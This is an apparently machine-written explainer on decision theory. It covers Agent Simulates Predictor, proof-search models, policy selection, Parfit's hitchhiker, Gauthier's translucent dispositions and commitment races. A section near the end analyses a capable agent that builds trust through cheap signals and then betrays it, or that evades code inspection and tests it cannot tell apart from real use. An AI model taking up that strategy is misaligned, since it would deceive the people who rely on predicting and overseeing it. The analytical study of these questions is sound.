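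The agent in ASP follows UDT and can run the predictor's whole program. The predictor is too slow to run the agent, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and roughly how much the agent can compute. It makes its forecast by reasoning about such an agent in general terms. Suppose the predictor has time for a million steps and the agent has time for a trillion:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast.
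2. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whichever forecast it finds, so the agent takes both boxes.
3. The predictor can work all of this out without running the agent, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

The agent gets $1,000, and it would have done better with less computing power. If it had been too slow to reproduce the forecast, UDT would have prescribed one-boxing, the predictor would have foreseen this, and the agent would have received $1,000,000.

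UDT normally recommends one-boxing because the agent considers what would be true if it made each choice, including what the predictor would do. But this agent has already deduced the forecast and gives it a probability of 1. Supposing that it will take one box doesn't change that probability, so the agent no longer treats the forecast as depending on its choice. An EDT agent loses the money for much the same reason: once it knows the forecast, its choice gives it no further evidence about what the predictor put in the box. A CDT agent loses nothing by being able to deduce the forecast, because it would have taken both boxes anyway.

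The problem in Slepnev's post is consistent, though one reader thought it contradicted itself because the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent assumes the forecast would be the same whatever it chose. The forecast is correct. The agent may be wrong about what would have happened if it had been going to one-box, but it never one-boxes, so it never finds out. Another reader argued that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, would also take both boxes and find the opaque one empty in the ordinary Newcomb problem. AIXI could easily work out whether that box was full, and the predictor could easily foresee that AIXI would then take both.

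As with a known trait, an agent following EDT takes both boxes only if it is almost certain of the forecast. A weak predictor could therefore protect the agent from taking both boxes by using notes the agent hasn't seen.

### The same problem with formal proofs

A reader also complained that Slepnev's version didn't specify what happens if the predictor can't prove either choice. Slepnev also devised a more exact model in which the agent and the predictor have different strengths. One has stronger axioms, and the other can search through more proofs.

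The model uses two systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the set theory ZFC. ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves about whole numbers is true.

The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof of one-boxing, and leaves the box empty if it finds a proof of two-boxing or no proof. The agent looks for a proof that one of its choices would pay $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It makes the first choice for which it finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none.

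Suppose the agent uses ZFC but only considers proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor searches all the proofs in PA:

1. ZFC proves that if PA proves the agent will one-box, then the agent will one-box.
2. The agent always finishes in a limited number of steps, so PA can write out its whole run. ZFC therefore also proves that if the agent one-boxes, PA proves it.
3. So ZFC proves that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent one-boxes.
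4. It follows that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent finds this proof if its length limit is high enough, and takes only the opaque box.

The agent won't find a proof of a higher payoff first, as long as ZFC is consistent. If it found a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, it would take both boxes. The predictor would then find a proof that the agent two-boxes and leave the box empty, so the agent would get $1,000. Writing out these steps would give a proof in ZFC that two-boxing pays $1,000, which contradicts the first proof, so ZFC would be inconsistent.

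Now swap the systems. The predictor uses ZFC with a length limit, and the agent searches all the proofs in PA:

1. The predictor's search has a limit, so PA can write out its whole run and prove whether it filled the box.
2. If it filled the box, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so the agent takes both boxes.
3. If it left the box empty, the best payoff the agent can find a proof for is $1,000, from two-boxing, so it again takes both.
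4. ZFC can prove all this in a short proof. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

The crucial difference is that the agent using PA proves directly what is in the box, without connecting the contents to its own choice. The agent using ZFC can't run the predictor's unlimited search, so it relies on a proof that connects the contents of the box to its choice.

This doesn't show that stronger axioms alone would rescue the agent in ASP. Swapping the systems also swaps the computing power, so the agent that wins the million is the one whose predictor can search further than it can. (No real program can search infinitely many proofs. A finite version of the model gives one side a length limit far above the other's.)

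The losing agent also can't confirm that its predictor reasons consistently, because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent. Arguably, an agent in this position is right to take both boxes, but it is still worrying that PA proves one-boxing would pay nothing and doesn't prove it would pay $1,000,000.

If the agent's system A and the predictor's system B each had an axiom that the other is consistent, both would be inconsistent, as a commenter on *Example decision theory problem* noted. If A contained a contradiction, B could check it and prove that A is inconsistent, which would contradict B's axiom. So if B is consistent, A must be too. A can follow this argument, and it has the consistency of B as an axiom, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, A is then inconsistent, and the same argument applies to B. The commenter thought one could therefore call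 the predictor's advantage unfair, since the agent can't have it too.

### A person who gains from a stronger opponent

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Slepnev in which a less capable player takes advantage of a more capable one. A person plays against an agent that follows UDT and can fully simulate the person. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

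The person doesn't quite know how UDT works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. They conclude that the agent will foresee whatever they write and make the best of it:

| Person writes | Agent's best reply | Person gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | No reply is better than another | $10 or nothing | Nothing |

So the person writes 9, the agent foresees this and writes 1, and the person gets nine times as much. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that being unable to simulate the agent gives the person something like an "epistemic high ground". They find it unsatisfactory that being better at prediction can leave an agent worse off.

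The game is also a counterexample to the claim that only an equally capable party can predict an agent. The person correctly predicts the exact number a far more capable agent will write, and can do so *because* the agent is so capable. Against an opponent who couldn't simulate them and wrote 5 as a fair split, the person would get nothing by writing 9. The prediction also relies on the agent accepting $1 rather than holding out for more.

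### Choosing before working out the forecast

An agent in ASP could avoid the loss by deciding to one-box before it runs the predictor's program. If it did so in its first thousand steps, a predictor with a million steps could simulate the whole decision and fill the box. The agent could then use the rest of its trillion steps for something else.

The difficulty is finding a general rule that would make an agent do this. A reader asked Slepnev whether the agent could prove that using any proof above a certain length would leave it with only $1,000. It could, but the version of UDT that Slepnev had formalized gave the agent no way to act on that conclusion. The agent can safely find the long proof that reveals the forecast as long as it doesn't base its choice on that proof, so it needs a rule for which of its own conclusions to ignore.

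The agent can't ignore everything it learns late. A chess program that settled on a move in its first thousand steps would play badly, and an agent that decided everything that way would lose most of its ability. The agent also can't simply check for problems like ASP at the very start, as a commenter on Demski's proposal suggested, because its earliest beliefs may be too poor for it to recognize them.

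### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski's proposal, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), is to have an early stage of the agent's reasoning decide how to use what later stages find out. The agent is a logical inductor, so its probabilities improve the longer it runs. Demski has it choose in two steps:

1. The agent runs for a small number of stages, f(n), and uses its probabilities at that point to choose a policy. A policy is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs and outputs an action.
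2. The agent runs on to stage n, gives its improved beliefs to the policy, and does what the policy outputs.

In Demski's version of ASP, the predictor is also a logical inductor, but it only has time to reach stage g(n), which is less than n. Suppose the agent runs for a million stages, the predictor runs for a thousand, and the agent chooses its policy at stage 20, which is about the base-2 logarithm of a million. At stage 20, the agent doesn't yet know the forecast, so its choice of policy still seems to affect what the predictor will do. The predictor has time to reproduce those 20 stages and see which policy the agent chose. The agent therefore chooses to one-box, and sticks to this when it later works out that the box is full.

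The agent's best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, the agent does best to one-box just over 95% of the time and take both boxes otherwise, which adds almost $50 to its average winnings. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent does best to one-box every time.

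The method depends on choosing f(n) well. If the agent waited until stage 10,000 to choose its policy, it might already know the forecast and would face the ASP problem again. At stage 2, its beliefs might be too unreliable for it to choose a sensible policy. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because he has no principled way to find the right stage, and his results only describe what happens as n grows without limit. The agent is also stuck with the policy it chose early on, unless that policy happens to include a good way of reconsidering.

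Demski's flower-planting example shows how easily an agent can know too much. A creator inspects an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never exist. While it is still unsure whether the creator ran it, it should choose to plant them. But if its starting information includes sensory observations, it can immediately infer that it exists, and it sees no reason to plant them.

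The method also seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 to the agent and not crossing is worth 5. But if the agent crosses only as a random experiment to learn about its options, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. The agent should cross on purpose, but Demski argues that it will instead find a proof, using Löb's theorem, that crossing is bad, and will refuse to cross from then on. Choosing the policy earlier only delays this, because f(n) keeps growing. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and a commenter doubted that it works.

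Demski thinks, more broadly, that the question of what "would" happen if an agent chose differently has no uniquely correct answer. With little processing power, the agent can see the forecast as depending on its choice, but with more, it sees the forecast as already settled. He thinks the answers at some levels of processing power come closer than others to what people mean by the question.

### Asymptotic decision theory

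*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains why it is hard for an agent that faces the boxes every day to learn to one-box from experience. Suppose a learner usually two-boxes but sometimes tries one-boxing at random. A weak predictor can't foresee these rare experiments, so it leaves the box empty on those days too. The learner finds that one-boxing pays $1,000 less every time, so it two-boxes more and more often and ends up with $1,000 a day.

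Asymptotic decision theory doesn't rely on such experiments. The agent starts with a list of strategies and a list of models of its environment. Each model specifies what a strategy would earn if the agent followed it. On each round, the agent does the following:

1. It puts its own behaviour into each model, and sets aside any model whose expected payoff doesn't match what actually happens.
2. For each remaining model, it estimates how much it could earn by choosing the best strategy on its list.
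3. It picks the model with the highest estimate and acts on the best strategy for that model.

If the result is disappointing, that model is less likely to survive the check on the next round.

In the true model of ASP, the strategy is an input to both the predictor's reasoning and the agent's choice. Under this model, "always one-box" earns $1,000,000 and "always two-box" earns $1,000. If the agent adopts this model, it learns to one-box every time.

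One serious limit of the theory is that its list of models has to be finite. With an infinite list, an agent that always believes the most optimistic model not yet ruled out can be misled forever. For example, a button might give the agent an electric shock every time it is pressed. One model predicts endless rewards after one shock, another after two, another after three, and so on. However many shocks the agent has had, some model still predicts that the next press will bring a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

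Asymptotic decision theory also treats each choice separately, so it doesn't naturally handle plans that take several steps. It's also unclear how good the agent's choices are in general. The writeup gives a counterexample to one of the theory's original theorems and leaves open whether the agent eventually does as well as if it had optimized for any one of its surviving models. A follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, proves a result of this kind, but it uses a stricter check on the models and adds some conditions.

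### Whether ASP is a fair test

No decision theory can do well on every imaginable problem, because someone could always invent one that punishes its followers. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong considers a problem that punishes everyone except "alphabetical decision theorists". Newcomb's problem seems fair by comparison, since the forecast depends only on what the agent chooses, not on how it reaches that choice.

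Leong doubts that ASP can be defended this way. Suppose one agent takes a single box because of a short rule, and another does so because of a trillion-step calculation. They make the same choice, but the predictor can follow only the short rule, so only the agent with that rule finds a full box. ASP therefore also fails the test for theories like UDT in Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, which requires the payoff to depend on what the agent would do given any sensory information. A commenter on Slepnev's post called ASP ill-posed, arguing that the world may respond to an agent's strategy but not to the decision theory that produced it.

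Fairness is hard to define, though. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* discusses an "evil" problem that singles out one theory even though the payoff depends only on the choice. There are two boxes, one plain and one shiny, and you may take only one. A predictor works out which box your favourite decision theory would choose and puts $1,000 in the other. You expect to find no money in whichever box you choose, so you take the shiny one, which is itself worth $10 to you. Followers of other theories foresee this, take the plain box and get $1,000. Anyone who takes the plain box gets the same amount, so the problem passes the simple test, but it hardly seems fair to your theory.

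One defence of ASP changes the problem by imagining a long series of rounds in which the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. If the agent keeps one-boxing, the predictor will come to expect it, however complicated the agent's code is, so only the agent's policy matters. In the original version, though, the predictor may study only the agent's code and ignore its past choices. In that case, one-boxing for a thousand rounds won't make it fill the box.

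Another defence, which seems better, is that a problem deserves attention if it captures something in real life, whether or not it is fair. Every real predictor can follow some kinds of reasoning but not others, so a rule against problems that depend on how an agent reasons would exclude nearly every imperfect predictor that studies its target. The fairness complaint is stronger against the idea that computing power is itself harmful. The agent in ASP loses because it bases its choice on the forecast, which it could have avoided doing with the same computing power.

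### Choices that a weak predictor can follow

A weak predictor can be right about an agent without its forecast depending on the agent's choice in any way that would help the agent. Suppose the predictor in ASP fills the opaque box only if it can establish that the agent will one-box:

| How the agent decides | What the predictor can establish | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on one-boxing by a short rule | It will one-box | $1,000,000 |
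| Works out the forecast, then takes whatever pays more | It will two-box | $1,000 |
| One-boxes because of a calculation too long for the predictor to follow | Nothing | $0 |

The predictor is right about the agent that works out the forecast. But if that agent had one-boxed because of some late and complicated argument, the predictor would not have predicted it, and the box would still have been empty. The forecast changes along with the choice only if the choice rests on reasoning that the predictor can follow.

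The rest of the agent can be far beyond the predictor's understanding. The program with ten billion lines of code meets the condition if its main routine is to one-box against any sufficiently accurate predictor. It fails if the routine starts by finding out what is in the box, if possible, and then takes whatever pays more. The two routines are equally easy to read, and a predictor that reads the second will leave the box empty if it knows the program can work out the forecast.

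## Why a capable agent may make itself predictable

The agent in ASP earns its million by choosing in a way that a weaker predictor can foresee. Agents often benefit when others can foresee what they will do. A borrower wants the bank to expect repayment, and a country wants its neighbours to expect it to fight back if attacked. Such agents have a reason to make themselves easier to predict, but the objection from superior intelligence assumes that the agent gives the predictor no help.

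### Parfit's hitchhiker

Suppose you are stranded in a desert with no money. A driver offers to take you to town if you promise to pay him once you get there. He can't enforce the promise, so he takes you only if he predicts that you will keep it. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after Derek Parfit.

Once you are in town, paying gets you nothing, because the driver has already rescued you. Agents following CDT or EDT therefore refuse to pay, and a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert. Agents following FDT or UDT pay. In *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, Critch argues that it can be rational to act in a trustworthy way solely to have deserved someone's trust earlier.

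Let R be the driver's accuracy, equal for payers and refusers. If you value rescue at $100,000 and the driver wants $10,000, the two dispositions are worth:

Paying: R × ($100,000 − $10,000)

Refusing: (1 − R) × $100,000

With a driver who is right 80% of the time, a disposition to pay is worth $72,000 and a disposition to refuse is worth $20,000. If V is the value of rescue and C is the payment, paying is the better disposition when:

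R > V/(2V − C)

| Promised payment | Accuracy above which a disposition to pay is worth having |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50.3% |
| $10,000 | 52.6% |
| $50,000 | 66.7% |
| $90,000 | 90.9% |

If the driver isn't equally accurate about both kinds of hitchhiker, the advantage of being a payer depends on how much more often he picks up payers than refusers. When the payment is $10,000, payers do better if their chance of a lift is more than about 1.11 times a refuser's. A very suspicious driver who takes 10% of payers and 5% of refusers still gives payers twice the chance, so a disposition to pay is worth $9,000 and a disposition to refuse is worth $5,000.

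The decision theories differ on whether the agent should pay once it is in town, but they mostly recommend the same thing beforehand. Before the driver assesses it, an agent following CDT would give itself a lasting disposition to pay if it could, because that disposition would cause the driver to stop.

### Ways of becoming predictable, and what they cost

An agent can adopt a simple rule, such as always paying what it has promised. The driver then only has to find out whether the agent follows the rule. But a simple rule also applies to cases the agent didn't foresee, such as one where the driver turns out to have stranded the agent by stealing its car. The agent could add exceptions, but the driver would then have to predict how the agent will interpret them.

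Deciding early can help too, as it does in ASP, but the agent can't use what it learns afterwards. For example, if you discover in town that you need the $10,000 for a doctor, you still have to pay the driver.

An agent can also limit its deliberation on one matter and think freely about everything else. In the comments on *Diagonalization*, Nesov suggests that an agent can keep some observations in a separate compartment and learn from them without letting them influence all its choices. A hitchhiker could work out how much money they would save by refusing to pay, as long as that conclusion didn't affect whether they paid.

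In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) discusses an extreme way to limit deliberation, which he calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber sees that threats no longer work and leaves. But until the drug wears off, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them.

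Finally, an agent can open its design to inspection, like the programs whose code FairBot reads. But hostile readers can then see the agent's weaknesses, and bluffing becomes much harder. If the agent later improves its code, it may have to let everyone inspect the new version.

All these drawbacks are smaller when the restriction covers fewer decisions. The ten-billion-line program's readable rule for Newcomb's problem limits how it chooses boxes but not how it designs aircraft.

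### Gauthier's argument for partly visible dispositions

In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does what it expects to be best for itself, so it breaks a promise whenever it expects to gain by doing so. A constrained maximizer keeps cooperative agreements with partners it expects to keep them too, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximizer.

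*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) sets out Gauthier's argument as it applies to agents whose dispositions are fully visible. In Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, a straightforward maximizer always gets 1, the payoff for mutual defection, because nobody will cooperate with it. A constrained maximizer gets 2 with partners of its own kind and 1 with everyone else, so it never does worse than a straightforward maximizer.

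Parfit objected that it would be better still to look trustworthy while remaining ready to break promises. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this because they can't always hide their intentions during a negotiation, so on balance they do better by really being trustworthy.

The same Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets nothing, can be used to work out how visible the dispositions have to be. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for its own kind and loses out. The average payoffs are:

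Constrained maximizer: 1 + r × p − (1 − r) × q

Straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2 × r × q

Constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers when p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r, where p is how often they recognize each other, q is how often they mistake a straightforward maximizer for one of their own, and r is their share of the population. Suppose p is 80% and q is 20%. If constrained maximizers make up half the population, they average 1.3 and straightforward maximizers average 1.2. If they make up a quarter, they average 1.05 and straightforward maximizers average 1.1. So a partly hidden disposition can be worth having, but only if enough other agents have it too.

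This calculation holds r fixed while one agent chooses its disposition. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument may therefore apply only to one newcomer in a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone adopted whichever disposition was doing better, r would change. With the figures above, constrained maximizers would spread if they initially made up more than a third of the population and die out if they made up less.

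Mintoff also points out that if two constrained maximizers each cooperate only when they expect the other to, each may wait for the other and neither will cooperate. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots avoid this problem and cooperate. Mintoff considers a suggestion by the philosopher Richmond Campbell that constrained maximizers should look for agents who would return cooperation when moving second, which is what the driver looks for in a hitchhiker.

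### Choosing as if everyone knew

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) proposes a rule for people who judge actions by their consequences. When he considers an option, he pretends choosing it would cause everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. If a friend has told him a secret, one downside of sharing it is that the friend wouldn't have told him. A hitchhiker who follows this rule pays, because a driver who knew the hitchhiker would refuse wouldn't have stopped.

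People can't see Christiano's future choices. He argues that they base their expectations on his past behaviour, his reputation, the behaviour of similar people, their reasoning about him, and their reading of his manner. He thinks all of these give him reasons to behave with integrity, and that together they lead to basically the same decisions as if people could foresee his choices.

The argument is weakest when the predictor bases its expectations on similar people. A driver who relies on his experience with other hitchhikers will expect the same of you whatever you do, unless their choices are linked to yours. Christiano thinks such links matter, and he also cares how the driver will treat later hitchhikers. But he accepts that some of his reasons count only because he follows UDT rather than CDT.

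He also argues that a low chance of getting caught is less tempting than it seems. Suppose Bob can gain $100 by cheating Alice. If she would catch him half the time, a penalty of $200 is enough to cancel his expected gain. If she would catch him only 5% of the time, she needs a penalty of $2,000. Alice also sees hard-to-detect behaviour less often, so she draws a stronger conclusion from each case.

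Christiano's rule differs from always keeping one's word. He says he would probably lie if declining to answer would itself give away the answer. A commenter objects that people will trust him only as far as he meets ordinary standards of honesty, however good his own standard is. This matters for predictability because a rule helps a predictor less if the predictor finds it unfamiliar or hard to apply.

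### Seeming predictable and then deviating

Parfit accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to keep promises, but he denies that acting on it must then be rational. The disposition may help you negotiate an agreement but become a burden when you have to keep your promise, so you would do better to lose it just long enough to break that promise. A driver therefore has to predict whether your disposition will last until you reach town.

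In the $10,000 example, a hitchhiker who fools the driver gets the full $100,000 instead of $90,000. If the driver picks up 95% of honest payers, they average $85,500. A deceiver does better only by fooling the driver more than 85.5% of the time, so he has to be almost as convincing as an honest payer.

A capable agent may be able to win a predictor's trust and then betray it if the predictor relies on signs that don't bind the agent, such as promises, a sincere manner or a good record in small matters. Keeping a hundred promises of $10 costs only $1,000, and the record might persuade someone to trust the agent with $1 million. An agent that knows which signs the predictor looks for can also focus on producing them.

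Capability helps an agent much less if the predictor reads the code that will make the choice and can check that nobody changes it afterwards. It also helps less if the predictor runs copies of the agent that can't tell whether they are in a test. A more capable agent may still defeat these checks, but doing so takes more than pretending convincingly.

Agents can also have reason to cooperate if they fear their intentions will be detected. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) proposes to explain human cooperation by assuming that people think their intentions might show. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose your partner will cooperate unless they detect that you plan to defect. You get 2 if you cooperate, 3 if you defect undetected, and 1 if you are detected, so defecting is worse on average whenever the chance of detection is above one half. An agent that is very good at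 hiding its intentions loses this reason to cooperate.

If other parties realize that a capable agent can hide its intentions, they may stop trusting its promises, even if it always keeps them. A capable agent that means to cooperate may therefore gain more from opening its design to inspection than a less capable agent whose intentions are already easy to read.

### What learning agents settle into

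Agents can also learn a predictable policy by trial and error, without considering whether being predictable benefits them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. On careful days it has fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so these trials favour careful driving.

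Then the manufacturer sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment couldn't measure the effects of this reputation because it only tested careful driving on a given day.

Bell and colleagues study such cases with a model in which rewards depend on both the agent's action and its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing pays 15 or 5. The probability that the box is full, p, equals the agent's probability of one-boxing. For any given p, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. But the policy earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is to one-box every time.

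Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if the estimates become accurate for every action, such a learner can settle only into a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one under which no action would bring more reward than the ones the agent takes.

Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable. A learner that usually one-boxed but occasionally tried two-boxing would find that two-boxing paid 15 instead of 10, and would do it more often. The box would then be empty more often, but two-boxing would still pay 5 more than one-boxing. Such a learner can only settle into always two-boxing, which earns 5 a round instead of 10. A learner that stops experimenting can settle into one-boxing, but only because it never finds out how much two-boxing would pay.

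In Death in Damascus, choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. A learner that nearly always picks its current favourite can't settle into this policy because it never mixes the cities evenly. Another common kind of learner gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimated values. In simulations of an uneven version of the problem, this kind reliably found the right mixture if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

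Some learners may never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each of three actions a third of the time, but a learner that gets close to this policy tends to move away again. They also simulated rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, where a win earns the learner 1 point and a defeat loses it 10. The learners kept switching between moves, and one kind stuck with each move for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never settle, but they haven't proved it.

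A predictor who knows that an agent learns in this way and will keep experimenting can therefore conclude that it won't settle into one-boxing. The result doesn't cover every kind of learner. Earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues found that learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions come to choose the policy with the best expected payoff. The car manufacturer could do something similar by comparing towns where its cars have different reputations.

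### Exploitation and commitment races

Other drivers cut off a careful car because they know it will brake. Similarly, the person who writes 9 in Slepnev's number game exploits an agent that is sure to accept the remaining dollar. The car and the agent might both do better if others expected them not to yield.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws their steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions will give in to commitments they learn about, so each gains by committing first. An agent counts as first if it commits before it has worked out or discovered what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier.

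So each agent is under pressure to commit before it has thought enough. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, both crash. Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each rewrite themselves to punish bullies, but have slightly different ideas of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

Parfit describes a commitment that was reasonable to make but goes wrong. You and he are on a desert island, and you keep threatening to set off a bomb unless he obeys you. He makes himself ignore all threats, so that you will have no reason to make them. But in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow both of you up unless he gives you a coconut. If he keeps to his policy, you both die.

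Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such disastrous commitments, because they may commit before they are wise enough to foresee the results and choose better. People rarely make devastating threats or fight destructive wars over them, but he says an AI system could bind itself more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code. He calls his claims "weakly held" and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

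In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system (ASI) could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within four days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

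Committing early is safer in Newcomb's problem because the predictor follows a fixed rule rather than trying to commit before the agent does, and because a commitment to one-box threatens nobody.

### When to be predictable

Whether an agent gains from being foreseen depends on what the other party does with the forecast:

| Situation | If the other party foresees the choice | What helps the agent |
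|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | It rescues a payer and leaves a refuser | Being a predictable payer |
| Matching pennies | The matcher wins the agent's money | Tossing a coin that the matcher can't foresee |
| Chicken | It drives on if the agent will swerve, and swerves if the agent won't | Being predictably stubborn, unless the other driver is too |

Even in a pure contest, unpredictable behaviour can backfire. *Diagonalization* recommends acting erratically against a stronger adversary, because this makes the agent harder to predict. A commenter replies that if the adversary can already predict everything the agent does, an erratic move may be what it was trying to provoke. The agent should then stick to a fixed protocol, which leaves the adversary fewer actions to choose from. Con artists, for example, often need an employee to break the rules.

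An agent can also be predictable about some matters and not others. A company may publish its refund policy and keep its bid at an auction secret. This is harder when the same choice matters to both friends and rivals. Pedestrians are safer if they know a self-driving car will brake for them, but drivers who know it will brake can cut it off.
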